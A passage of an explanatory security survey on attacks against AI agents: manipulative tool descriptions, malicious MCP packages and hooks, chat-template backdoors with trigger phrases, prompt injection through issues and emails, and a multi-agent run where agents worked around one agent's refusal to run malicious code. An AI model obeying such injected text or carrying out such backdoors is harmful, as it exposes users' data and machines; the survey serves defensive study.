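With ten tools available, the stand-in agent chose the malicious tool in 88.7% of tests on real MCP tools. Models not used in the tuning chose it 81.9% of the time on average, and GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 92.1%. In the main test, the attacker's tool competed with one honest equivalent, so a model with no preference would choose it about half the time. Two older attacks in the same test succeeded 43% and 48% of the time, no better than an exact copy of the honest tool might do.

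In a harder test, the model could choose between one malicious tool and three honest tools that could do the job. It still chose the malicious tool 75.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random choice. Dai and colleagues also report a rate of 95.0% with three malicious tools and one honest tool, but random choice would have favored the attacker 75% of the time.

All these results depend on the malicious tool already being in the library or installed by the user. The models tested were also fairly old, and the newest from a leading American developer was GPT-5.

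### An example with three equivalent tools

Suppose a company's agent translates 900 confidential letters a month and has three equally good translation tools, A, B and C. C's provider then rewrites its description, and C's share of the calls rises from a third to 80%:

| | Even choice | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to A, B and C | 300, 300, 300 | 90, 90, 720 |
| Letters that C's provider can read | 300 | 720 |
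| False translations, if C falsifies 5% | 15 | 36 |
| Chance that C receives all five letters in one customer's file | 0.4% | 33% |

The last row assumes that the agent chooses independently for each letter. In practice, a model often repeats its choice, which would raise both figures.

C's provider can read the letters even if every translation is perfect, so the company may never notice a problem. If each call costs the same, C's income rises by 140%, while A and B each lose 70% of theirs. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes a further step, in which the attacker words the tool so that the agent selects it and includes sensitive information in the call's arguments.

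An uneven split does not prove that anyone has attacked the system. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured how far models depart from an even choice when no attacker is present:

```
Bias = ½ × the sum of |each tool's share − 1/K|,  for K equivalent tools
```

This is the fraction of calls that would have to move to make the split even. In the example it is 47% after the rewrite. Across ten groups of five real tools, the seven models averaged between 25% and 37% without any manipulation.

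The best predictor of a tool's share of selections was how closely its description matched the request. The attack in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) coordinates the wording of a user-facing prompt with a skill's description, so that the agent picks the skill without being told to. The model's familiarity with a tool also matters. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on text full of one tool's details, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A provider might therefore gain calls by spreading text about its tool across the web, without editing the tool's description.

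### When a persuasive description is an attack

Every provider wants models to choose its tool, so a persuasive description is not an attack merely because it persuades. Sneh and colleagues compare their method's effect to search engine optimization. They still call it malicious because it disadvantages other providers, although any successful advertisement also does this.

Intent is the most natural test of whether a tool description is malicious, but nobody can determine it from the text, because an honest provider and a thief could publish identical descriptions.

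Checking whether a claim is true is easier, but only for some claims. A directory can verify whether a tool has 100,000 users but not whether it is "reliable". An inaccurate description is also weak evidence of an attack, because honest providers make mistakes. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that MCP descriptions often misstate or leave out important details of what a tool does.

Harm to the user is the most useful test of whether a tool's provider is an attacker. If C secretly passes the letters to a stranger, its provider is an attacker even if the description is accurate, because the description leads the model to send C the letters. If C translates as well as its rivals and its provider merely invents the user count, the case is closer to false advertising. Rivals lose income, but users lose little unless C is slower or more expensive.

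Even so, there is a good reason to set stricter rules for tool descriptions than for advertisements. People can discount an advertisement because they know it is one, but a user who leaves the choice of tool to an agent usually doesn't see the description.

The main directories set stricter rules that don't require proof of intent. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban unverifiable claims, comparisons with other products, and tool names such as `best` or `official`. They also ban descriptions that try to influence the model to choose one plugin's tools over another's. Anthropic (2026) requires descriptions to match the tool's function precisely, and Anthropic's *Review criteria* list promotion of products and services as a reason for rejection. A phrase such as "a reliable option" would arguably break OpenAI's rule on unverifiable claims, but a reviewer would have to notice it.

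### Rewriting and screening descriptions

Sneh and colleagues tested a defence in which the agent's own model rewrites every tool description in neutral language before choosing a tool. The table gives the share of calls that the attacker's tool received, where an even split would be 20%. The last column gives the results when the attacker had tuned the description against the defence.

| Model | Boast | Boast, rewritten | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, rewritten | ToolTweak, tuned against rewriting |
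|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 68.6% | 30.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.1% | 21.3% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 76.4% | 37.5% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.4% | 22.7% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 38.1% | 20.4% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 61.2% | 32.7% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |

Rewriting a tool's description removes most of the advantage gained from a crude boast, but much less of the advantage gained from ToolTweak. This may be partly because rewriting leaves the tool's name unchanged, and Sneh and colleagues found that names strongly influence which tool the model chooses. Rewriting also cannot correct false factual claims, because the model rewriting the description sees only the provider's text. TRUSTDESC could leave out such claims when the source code is available, because it writes descriptions from the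 code.

Screening is much better at catching tool descriptions that order the model to choose a tool than ones that persuade it to. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, a detector based on a language model flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions and none of the persuasive descriptions from their own attack. Across five detectors and two sets of tools, the highest detection rate for their attack was 6.4%. They also tried a specialized prompt injection detector, but it flagged every honest description, probably because any description of what a tool does resembles an instruction.

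People did no better than the software at spotting the attack descriptions. Twenty participants ranked descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). Honest descriptions had an average rank of 4.03, and those from Dai and colleagues' attack averaged 4.00, so showing users the description before each call would give them little protection.

Sneh and colleagues found that the attacker's tool descriptions were on average more predictable than the honest ones, so filters that look for unnatural text fail. A filter strict enough to catch the attacker's descriptions would also reject well-written honest ones. The attacker's descriptions were usually longer, and length and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) together separated most of them from the honest ones. However, an attacker who knew that a filter used length could write shorter descriptions.

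ToolHijacker also worked against models trained to resist prompt injection. In the smaller library, it succeeded 99.7% of the time against a model trained with StruQ and 96.7% against one trained with SecAlign. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the attack's tool descriptions, which stay on the subject of the user's task and so contain no unrelated instruction for the model to reject.

### Choosing at random among equivalent tools

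Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model list the tools that can handle the request, then having ordinary software pick one at random. Once a tool is on the list, persuasive wording no longer affects its chance of being picked. In tests without an attacker, 99.6% of the tools listed were suitable, and the lists included 88.6% of all suitable tools.

An attacker could still get more calls by publishing more tools. With two honest translators and one malicious one, the malicious tool gets a third of the calls. If the attacker publishes ten copies, the copies together get 83% (10 ÷ 12). The small model also processes tool descriptions, so an attacker could try to write a misleading description that causes it to list an unsuitable tool.

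Random choice also makes it harder to keep data confidential. A customer with five letters has an 87% chance of sending at least one to the malicious translator (1 − (2/3)^5), whereas an agent that always used the same honest tool would send it none. Choosing at random is fair to providers, but it is better suited to requests that contain no private information, such as those for weather reports.

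### Performance, popularity and identity

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that making models less sensitive to the wording of tool descriptions can only partly solve the problem, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving agents a record of each tool's past behaviour, collected from other agents by a trusted third party or through a decentralized system.

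A well-kept record of each tool's performance would expose a slow or inaccurate tool, but not one that translates perfectly and keeps a copy of every letter, because agents see only the result. An attacker could also run fake agents that submit good reports about the attacker's tool, and a new honest tool would start with no record.

Popularity is a weaker measure, and it is easy to fake in a tool's description. Faghih and colleagues gave models pairs of identical tools and added an invented popularity claim to one tool in each pair. GPT-4.1 used the tool with the claim 11% to 29% more often, while Qwen2.5-7B's choices barely changed. The number of users claimed made almost no difference for GPT-4.1, which used the tool 25% more often when the claim was 10,000 users and 27% more often when it was ten million.

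Blankenstein and colleagues found that promotional wording had little consistent effect, which seems to contradict this. But they compared the existing descriptions of 50 real tools, which differ in many ways. Faghih and colleagues changed only one sentence at a time, so their result is better evidence of what an attacker could gain.

Download and call counts kept by a directory are harder to forge than a claim in a tool's description, but an attacker can still inflate them with automated downloads or calls. Automated downloads would also distort HuggingGPT's ranking, which uses download counts. A successful selection attack also produces real usage. In the translation example, C ends the month with eight times as many calls as A or B, so a directory that ranked tools by use would list C first. Models tend to favour the tool listed first. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two identical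 tools, it used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

Providers have an incentive to try this. OpenAI offers better placement to plugins with high user satisfaction, and according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may in future recommend popular apps. Neither Faghih and colleagues nor the three attack studies tested forged download or usage counts, so the size of this risk is unknown.

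Verifying who provides a tool makes it harder to impersonate a known provider or to publish ten copies under ten names. OpenAI accepts plugins only from verified people or organizations, and Anthropic requires developers to show that they control the web addresses their software connects to. Verification would also let software choose at random among providers rather than tools, which would cut the attacker's share in the example from 83% back to a third.

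A verified provider can still be dishonest. For confidential letters, the operator can examine one translator in advance and send every letter to it, much as the operator of HuggingChat Omni assigns a model to each route. The choice then no longer depends on competing descriptions, but the safety of the letters depends entirely on that translator.

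## How compromised tools, packages and model files get into a system

Examining a translation tool in advance protects the letters only if the operator later runs the same program. The tool author's account, the registry or model hub that distributes the tool, the update process, and any other packages the tool loads all affect what runs. These make up the tool's *supply chain*, and in a *supply-chain attack* someone alters or replaces a component in it. The attacker may not need to deceive the model, because malicious code can run directly on the victim's computer.

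### Look-alike packages

Developers publish many MCP servers on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. An organization can reserve a prefix there so that nobody else can publish under names such as `@company/tool`, but anyone can publish under `tool` if that name is not already taken. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, describes a June 2026 case in which the package `mcp-server-postgres` imitated an official server for the Postgres database. Its script sent out details such as the computer's name during installation, so the attack worked even if no agent ever called the tool.

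Other look-alikes copy the names of a company's private packages. Some package managers search for a name both on the company's own server and on npm, then install the highest version they find. In May, Microsoft (2026) reported 33 malicious npm packages that exploited this weakness, including one numbered 100.100.100 so that it would outrank any real version.

A look-alike package can give an agent a tool that its user never chose. In February 2026, attackers published imitations of `claude-code` and other popular packages. The imitations stole credentials and registered a malicious MCP server in coding assistants such as Cursor, as Raj (2026) describes in *SANDWORM_MODE*. A developer who mistyped a package name while installing ordinary software could end up with a compromised agent.

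### Clean releases before a malicious one

Postmark, a service companies use to send email, had put the code of an MCP server on GitHub. Postmark says it had not published the code on npm, so the name `postmark-mcp` was free there. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company copied the code and published it under that name. The first releases worked properly. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own address, according to Koi, the security company that discovered it.

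If the agent in the Paris example had used this package, the model would have written a correct call with Bob as the only recipient. The tool would have truthfully reported that it had sent the email. A user who checked the call before approving it would have found nothing wrong, and pinning the tool's description would not have helped.

Koi describes a tool that built up trust over 15 versions and warns that a package can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded this package on 15 September and released the malicious version only two days later, on 17 September. A long list of past releases is therefore poor evidence that a package has been in use for long.

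The harm is also uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, and download counts include automated ones, so there may have been far fewer victims.

### Stolen accounts

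An honest developer's package can turn malicious if someone steals the credentials used to publish it. The Shai-Hulud worm automatically collects these credentials from infected computers and uses them to publish infected versions of more packages. In November 2025 it reached an MCP server from Postman, a maker of developer tools unrelated to Postmark. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of that server. They were versions of the official package, so taking care to choose the official package did not protect users.

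Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded more Shai-Hulud campaigns in April and May 2026. An August version compromised over 440 npm packages, according to OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026). Five days later, five GitHub repositories were still distributing infected settings files for Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. One of these repositories held the source code of a public MCP server.

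### Updates that add hooks

Some agent frameworks let a plugin define *hooks*, commands that run automatically when a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session or an edit to a file. The framework runs the command itself, so the model doesn't choose it and can't refuse it.

*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an update adds a malicious hook to a harmless plugin. In one demonstration, Claude Code loaded three new hooks from an update to a trusted plugin without notifying the user or asking for approval. The researchers also ran 40 attacks on each of 25 combinations of seven frameworks and five models, using isolated environments with fake files. Attacks succeeded in 770 of the 1,000 runs, counting only those whose full effect was confirmed by an outside check. No framework explicitly blocked an attack.

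| Framework | Attack success rate | Variation between models (standard deviation, in percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 65.0% | 0 |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| OpenCode | 90.6% | 4.5 |
| Hermes | 92.5% | 7.1 |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 9.4 |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 9.6 |

The choice of model made almost no difference in the first three frameworks. It mattered more in the others, where some hooks ran only if the model used a particular tool. On OpenHarness, for example, the success rate was 62.5% with GitHub Copilot and 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6. The attacker's goal also mattered. Attempts to raise the hook's privileges succeeded 93.5% of the time on average across the frameworks, but attempts to control the computer remotely succeeded only 41.7%, partly because of network restrictions.

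A second experiment compared hooks with poisoned tool descriptions. For each of 50 attacks from the MCPTox benchmark, the researchers wrote a hook that carried out the attack directly, and 46 succeeded. When the hook instead inserted the malicious description into the model's input and left the model to act on it, 28 succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's involvement, but in 12 of the 22 failures the hook never started, so the model could have ignored or refused the text in at most ten.

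All these figures assume that the victim has installed the plugin and received the update. The study did not measure how often either happens.

### Deadbugz: a server that changes after three calls

An attacker can also ask a project to install a malicious tool. Anyone on GitHub can submit a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's files. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports that on 10 August 2026 one account submitted 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added a remote MCP server called `productivity-suite` to the project's configuration. Four pointed to a hidden script on the user's computer, and the other two proposed entries for directories of tools.

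The server offered one tool for formatting text and one for summarizing it. It counted each client's calls and, after the third, began returning different tool descriptions and prompts. These contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. This delayed rug pull was designed so that someone who tried the tools once or twice would receive only harmless text.

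No project had merged any of the requests when Fogel checked; nineteen were closed and four were still open. Fogel triggered the change with harmless requests and confirmed that it matched the server's public source code, but reports no victims.

### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

A configuration file can be as dangerous as a program, because the host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration, such as `python weather_server.py`. MCP's software development kits run whatever command they receive. If the command does not start an MCP server, the host gets an error only after the command has run.

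In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical, systemic vulnerability affecting up to 200,000 servers. The company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and found serious flaws in products including LiteLLM and IBM's LangFlow. They also submitted a test package to 11 MCP registries, nine of which accepted it.

Most of the flaws let an outsider supply the launch command. The web interface of Letta, a platform for building agents, offered users only remote MCP servers, but Letta's computers also accepted requests to start local ones. OX Security ran a command on those computers by altering a request. In the coding application Windsurf, text from a malicious website could make the agent add a server to its own configuration. The server's launch command then ran without further action by the user.

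Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected, and that it was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. The protocol's rules support part of this reply. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposes that a client with one-click installation must show the user the exact command in full and get their approval. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* adds that a malicious local server can already run any code once someone has started it, and that the local connection "is not a sandbox".

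OX Security answered that tens of thousands of developers cannot be expected to discover the danger and guard against it. It proposed that developers define a list of allowed commands in advance, or set an option that explicitly permits unsafe ones. The option would be easy to add and useful as a warning, though a developer in a hurry could switch it on anyway. A list is stronger, but only if it covers whole commands rather than just program names. The agent-building tool Flowise already allowed only certain programs, and OX Security got around this by using an allowed program's option for running other commands.

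Anthropic's reply applies to someone who installs a server on their own computer and approves the command. It does not apply to Letta, whose operators never approved a visitor's command, or to Windsurf, which did not show the user what would change. But in both cases the application let untrusted text reach the launch command, which the security company Cantina also identifies as where the danger lies. A program that always starts the same trusted server does not have this flaw, so the 150 million downloads that OX Security cites show how widely developers use MCP but are weak evidence of how many systems an attacker could take over. ITPro reports that Anthropic later advised caution with local launches but left developers responsible for securing them.

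### Model files that run code when loaded

A model file consists mostly of numbers, but some formats can also store instructions for rebuilding parts of a program. In one such format, Python's *pickle*, an attacker can include any command, and it runs when someone loads the file. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 formats and found that pickle and its relatives were the most dangerous. Several formats used with the TensorFlow and Keras software could also run code through custom parts of a model. The researchers knew of no way to make newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF run code.

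Researchers built a scanner, MalHug, which ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese company Ant Group. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts among 176,000 datasets. Some of the files gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and others stole passwords from the browser.

These counts date from 2024, and the rate may be quite different now. They also cover only malicious code that the scanner could recognize. A model with a backdoor in its weights contains no such code, so MalHug would not have counted it.

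An attacker can also exploit someone else's reputation on a model hub. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who use leaked access tokens to publish from respected accounts, and others who register a name that a known organization has abandoned. A program that still loads the model by its old name may then download the attacker's file.

### Backdoors in chat templates

GGUF is a popular format for running models on one's own computer. It is safe from the pickle problem, but a GGUF file contains more than weights. It usually includes a *chat template*, a short program that turns a conversation into the single marked-up text that the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that changing this program is enough to create a backdoor. If T is the original template, the altered one works like this:

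```
T′(conversation) = attacker's instruction + T(conversation)
                     if the user's latest message contains the trigger
                 = T(conversation)
                     otherwise
```

The change takes fewer than ten lines and no training. Attackers can distribute it easily because developers tend to release models in full precision and leave volunteers to make the smaller GGUF versions that many people download. The attack does not affect people who use a model on its developer's servers, where the developer controls the template.

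In one test, an altered template contained a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the phrase "please answer precisely" appeared. With this trigger, average accuracy across 18 models fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model gave the correct answer, a priest, with the original template, but answered a doctor with the altered one. Without the trigger, the altered template had almost no effect.

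The researchers also tested a shopping agent that used a model with an altered template. The terms "Card Number" and "CVV", which would appear on any checkout page, triggered the attack. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the attacker, then completed the purchase as normal. In three trials that never reached it, the agent sent the attacker nothing.

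The attack succeeded on AgentDojo in 60.9% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. It often failed with Qwen because the model ran out of tokens or its reasoning covered only the user's task, so the lower rate is not good evidence that the model resists the attack. A defence that marks tool results as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the malicious instruction was not in a tool result.

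The template puts the instruction in the system message, which ranks highest in the instruction hierarchy. Training a model to respect that hierarchy more strictly could therefore make this attack work better. Fogel and colleagues found higher success rates among models that follow instructions more faithfully, but they did not establish that one causes the other.

Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files the researchers uploaded. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, and a template that only adds a sentence to a prompt contains neither. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, an application for running models locally, but neither company had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

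### What each safeguard stops

Four kinds of safeguard could keep a bad component out, and each leaves some routes open:

| Route | Fixing the exact version | Signatures | Safer file formats | Review by a registry or hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike package | No | If the user checks who signed it | No | Sometimes |
| Malicious update by the owner | Until the user upgrades | No | No | Sometimes |
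| Malicious update from a stolen account | Until the user upgrades | If the thief cannot sign | No | Sometimes |
| Remote server that changes its behaviour | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Code inside a model file | Only if the first copy was clean | If the user checks who signed it | Yes | Sometimes |
| Altered weights | Only if the first copy was clean | If the user checks who signed it | No | Rarely |
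| Altered chat template | Only if the first copy was clean | If the user checks who signed it | No | Possible, but not yet in use on Hugging Face |

Users can pin packages as well as descriptions by installing an exact version of a package and its dependencies, ideally checked against a hash. Anyone who had pinned an early release of `postmark-mcp` would have avoided the malicious line. But pinning also delays security fixes, so users have to upgrade eventually. Waiting a few days before each upgrade helps when other people discover an attack quickly. Wiz (2026) reported eight malicious versions of a package in August that stayed on npm for only about three hours. Users cannot pin a remote server such as `productivity-suite`, because its operator can change the code at any time.

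Plugins need an additional rule because an update can add a hook that the user never approved. Li and colleagues recommend that frameworks ask users to approve each changed hook. They reason from the design of their attack that this would reduce its success to zero, but they did not test it with real users, who might approve the hook anyway.

Publishers can sign packages, model files and tool definitions, and can attach a provenance record showing which source code a package came from and how it was built. Users who checked either one could have learned that `postmark-mcp` did not come from Postmark. Neither would have helped against a malicious update from the package's real owner. They also offer little protection if someone steals a publisher's account and can use the same system to sign new releases.

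GGUF files on Hugging Face have no signatures or provenance records, according to Fogel and colleagues. Adding them is difficult because converting a model to a smaller format changes its weights, so the original developer's signature no longer matches. The developer would have to publish the smaller version too, or users would have to trust whoever converted it. A Model Context Protocol security group still has proof of a server's identity on its list of topics.

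Chat templates are easier to check than weights because they are readable text. A user can compare a file's template with the original developer's, but this would raise false alarms because many organizations change the template for good reasons. A hub could do better by having people read every template once and then review each new one as it appears. This is realistic because Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 different templates in April 2026. Automated scanning alone would be weaker because an attacker can encode the trigger phrase or scatter the logic around the template.

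Registry review has a mixed record. Nine of 11 registries accepted OX Security's test package. Li and colleagues ran three scanners on 40 plugins with malicious hooks. Together the scanners missed 19, and Microsoft Defender by itself missed all 40. None of the scanners flagged any of 40 harmless plugins, but the researchers had written those plugins themselves. Reviewers who only try a tool would also miss a delayed change like the one in Deadbugz. Reading Deadbugz's source code would have revealed the three-call rule, but a remote server may not run the code that its operator publishes.

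An *inventory*, a list of every component in use, lets an organization check whether it is affected once someone discovers an attack, but it does not block any of these routes. Koi points out that MCP servers usually do not appear in companies' inventories, because developers install them on their own. After the developer of `postmark-mcp` deleted it from npm, the copies already on users' computers kept sending out emails. To find every affected machine, an inventory would have to record the version of each package and the hash of each model file. It would also have to include hooks and remote servers, which an ordinary list of installed software could easily leave out.

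## Misuse of an agent's own permissions, and unsafe combinations of tools

An attacker can misuse an agent's existing permissions to harm its user even if every component is genuine and up to date. A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

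### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could write debugging notes to any file the customer named. It also kept statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to the files there. According to EPFL, one of those files held the company's billing records.

A customer told the compiler to write its debugging notes to the billing file. The customer had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

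UT Austin's lecture notes *The Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler had two sources of authority. It needed the customer's to write the debugging notes and its own to write the statistics, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission.

Hardy's solution was *capabilities*. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could not have given it one for the billing file because the customer had none.

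### An agent with its user's credentials

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes a similar problem in an email assistant. Alice's assistant searches her mailbox for background when it drafts a reply. Bob has no access to the mailbox, but he can send Alice an email containing an indirect prompt injection. The assistant then uses Alice's access to find private information and includes it in the reply to Bob.

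| | Hardy's compiler | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacks permission | The customer | Bob |
| What that person supplies | A file name | An email |
| The check that passes | Can the compiler write to this file? | Can Alice's assistant read this message? |
| The harm | Lost billing records | Private information in a reply to Bob |

Unlike the assistant, the compiler follows fixed code, so the customer could choose which file it overwrote but could not make it email the billing records to a competitor. A programmer could also find and correct every line that writes to a file the customer names. Bob's email can request anything the assistant's tools allow, in any wording, so nobody can list all the possible misuses in advance. However, a language model may recognize the request as an attack and refuse, which the compiler could not do.

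Capabilities also work less well for an agent. While the assistant replies to Bob, the software could give it a capability for only the correspondence with him. That would prevent the theft, but the assistant could no longer check Alice's other messages to see when she is free to meet.

### Tools that are dangerous only together

An agent with one tool that reads private files and another that posts public comments can leak a file by posting its contents, and text from a stranger can lead it to do so. Reviewing each tool separately would miss this risk, because the first tool has no way to send anything out and the second cannot read the files. An agent with 58 tools, like the one in Anthropic's tool search example, has 1,653 possible pairs of tools and 30,856 groups of three.

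*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrated such an attack with GitHub's official MCP server. An attacker posted an issue with hidden instructions in a user's public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues there, the agent read the instructions, collected information from the user's private repository and published it in a pull request on the public one.

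The server worked as designed. It could reach the private repository because it works through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The researchers told DevClass that the problem was architectural rather than a flaw in the server's code. Users could prevent the attack by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow" instead. Limiting the agent's credential to the public repository would also have prevented this theft, though the user would then need a separate credential for private work.

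Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in Anthropic's Git server that its developers could fix in code. The server could turn any directory into a Git repository, did not properly enforce a setting meant to limit it to one repository, and passed unchecked arguments to Git commands. An attacker could exploit these flaws through prompt injection to delete files, or to read files into the model's input, however the server was configured.

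To run their own code, an attacker needed a filesystem server as well as the Git server. Git can run commands named in a repository's settings, so the attacker could use the Git server to create a repository, the filesystem server to write its settings, and the Git server again to trigger the command. Neither server had a tool for running arbitrary commands. Similarly, reading a file into the model's input did not leak it until another tool sent it out.

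Anthropic fixed one flaw in September 2025 and the other two in December, according to The Hacker News (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) reports that the Git server now rejects arguments that begin with a hyphen, which Git could interpret as options, and checks that any other arguments refer to something in the repository. No comparable check would solve the GitHub problem, because the user may want the agent to read issues, read private repositories and open pull requests.

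### Two rules for combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for the risk of data theft. Meta's version, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), also covers actions that change something. Both can serve as checklists:

```
Willison: an attacker may be able to steal data if the agent has
  1. access to private data
  2. exposure to untrusted content
  3. a way to send data out

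Meta: without human approval, an agent may have at most two of these
in one session
  A. it processes untrustworthy inputs
  B. it can access sensitive systems or private data
  C. it can change state or communicate externally
```

"Change state" means having a lasting effect, such as deleting a file or making a purchase. Meta offers the rule as a precaution until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

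Counting tools is not enough to apply either test. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, points out that GitHub's single server met all three of his conditions. Suppose an assistant has these five tools:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Sends data out | Changes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read files | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open web pages | No | Yes | Yes | No |
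| Send email | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete files | No | No | No | Yes |

Opening a web page sends data out because the agent transmits the page's address, and an attacker can get the agent to put private information in that address. The table assumes that the user wrote all the files. If the files included a downloaded document, "Read files" would be a source of untrusted content too.

The two rules give different results for different sets of tools:

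| Tools available | Willison's three conditions | Rule of Two | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | All met | Broken | Steal or delete files |
| All except "Send email" | All met | Broken | Steal data through a web address |
| Read email, delete files | Two met | Broken | Send an email that gets files deleted |
| Open web pages, delete files | Two met | Depends on what counts as "sensitive" | Publish a page that gets files deleted |
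| Read email, read files | Two met | Followed | Make the assistant give the user a false summary |

Removing the email-sending tool does not prevent leaks, because the agent can still send data out through the web tool. The third row shows the main advantage of Meta's rule, which is that it covers file deletion. Willison's test does not cover it because deleting files sends nothing out, and he presents the test only as a way to prevent data theft.

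An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can delete a user's files is harder to classify. It has all three of Meta's properties if permission to delete files counts as access to a sensitive system, but only two if "sensitive" covers only systems from which the agent can read secrets. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too lenient for this agent. An organization using the rule should therefore treat any tool that can cause serious damage as access to a sensitive system.

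The rule can also miss attacks that span sessions, because it applies to only one session at a time. An agent could read a malicious web page and save a note about it in one session, then read the note in another session that has access to private data. Each session might appear to have only two of the properties unless the software records that the note came from an untrusted page.

Both rules also depend on the tools being trustworthy. Suppose an agent has no access to untrusted content and only sends the user's private emails through `postmark-mcp`. It satisfies both rules, but the malicious version of that package copied every email to its developer. A compromised tool can also cause a bad payment by returning a false exchange rate, even if the agent has no access to private data.

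The Rule of Two can be hard to follow. Meta describes a useful assistant that reads new email from strangers, searches the user's old messages and sends replies, so it has all three properties. A person would have to approve its actions, and people who approve dozens of harmless replies a day may stop reading them.

### How one agent can mislead another

False results and an attacker's instructions can pass from one component to the next. When one agent reports to another, the receiving agent may treat the report as the first agent's own finding, even if an outsider wrote most of it.

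Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call this a confused deputy attack. In their simplest example, a user asks a team of agents to show the contents of a file:

1. The controller tells a file-reading agent to open the file.
2. The file contains a fake error message claiming that the only way to view it is to run it as a program.
3. The file-reading agent reports the error to the controller.
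4. The controller tells a code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

No agent in the team was compromised. The file-reading agent had no permission to run code, so the attacker reached the code-running agent through the controller. The attack exploited the team's ability to recover from errors, which is also what makes such teams useful.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with four models from 2024, repeating each combination of settings ten times. They reported that attacks through a web page that led the agents to download a file succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Simple averages of the paper's figures for each model would be 49% to 77%, so the researchers may have weighted the models unequally. Three older prompt injection templates almost never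 worked.

The fake error message is also an indirect prompt injection under the definition used here. The comparison therefore shows that an injection's wording matters, but it does not show that prompt injection in general fails against teams of agents.

A model's refusals did not reliably protect the team of agents. Teams using GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user directly asked them to, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of trials when the request came from the web page. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version with a warning not to execute it, and the code-running agent then executed it.

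### Prompts that copy themselves

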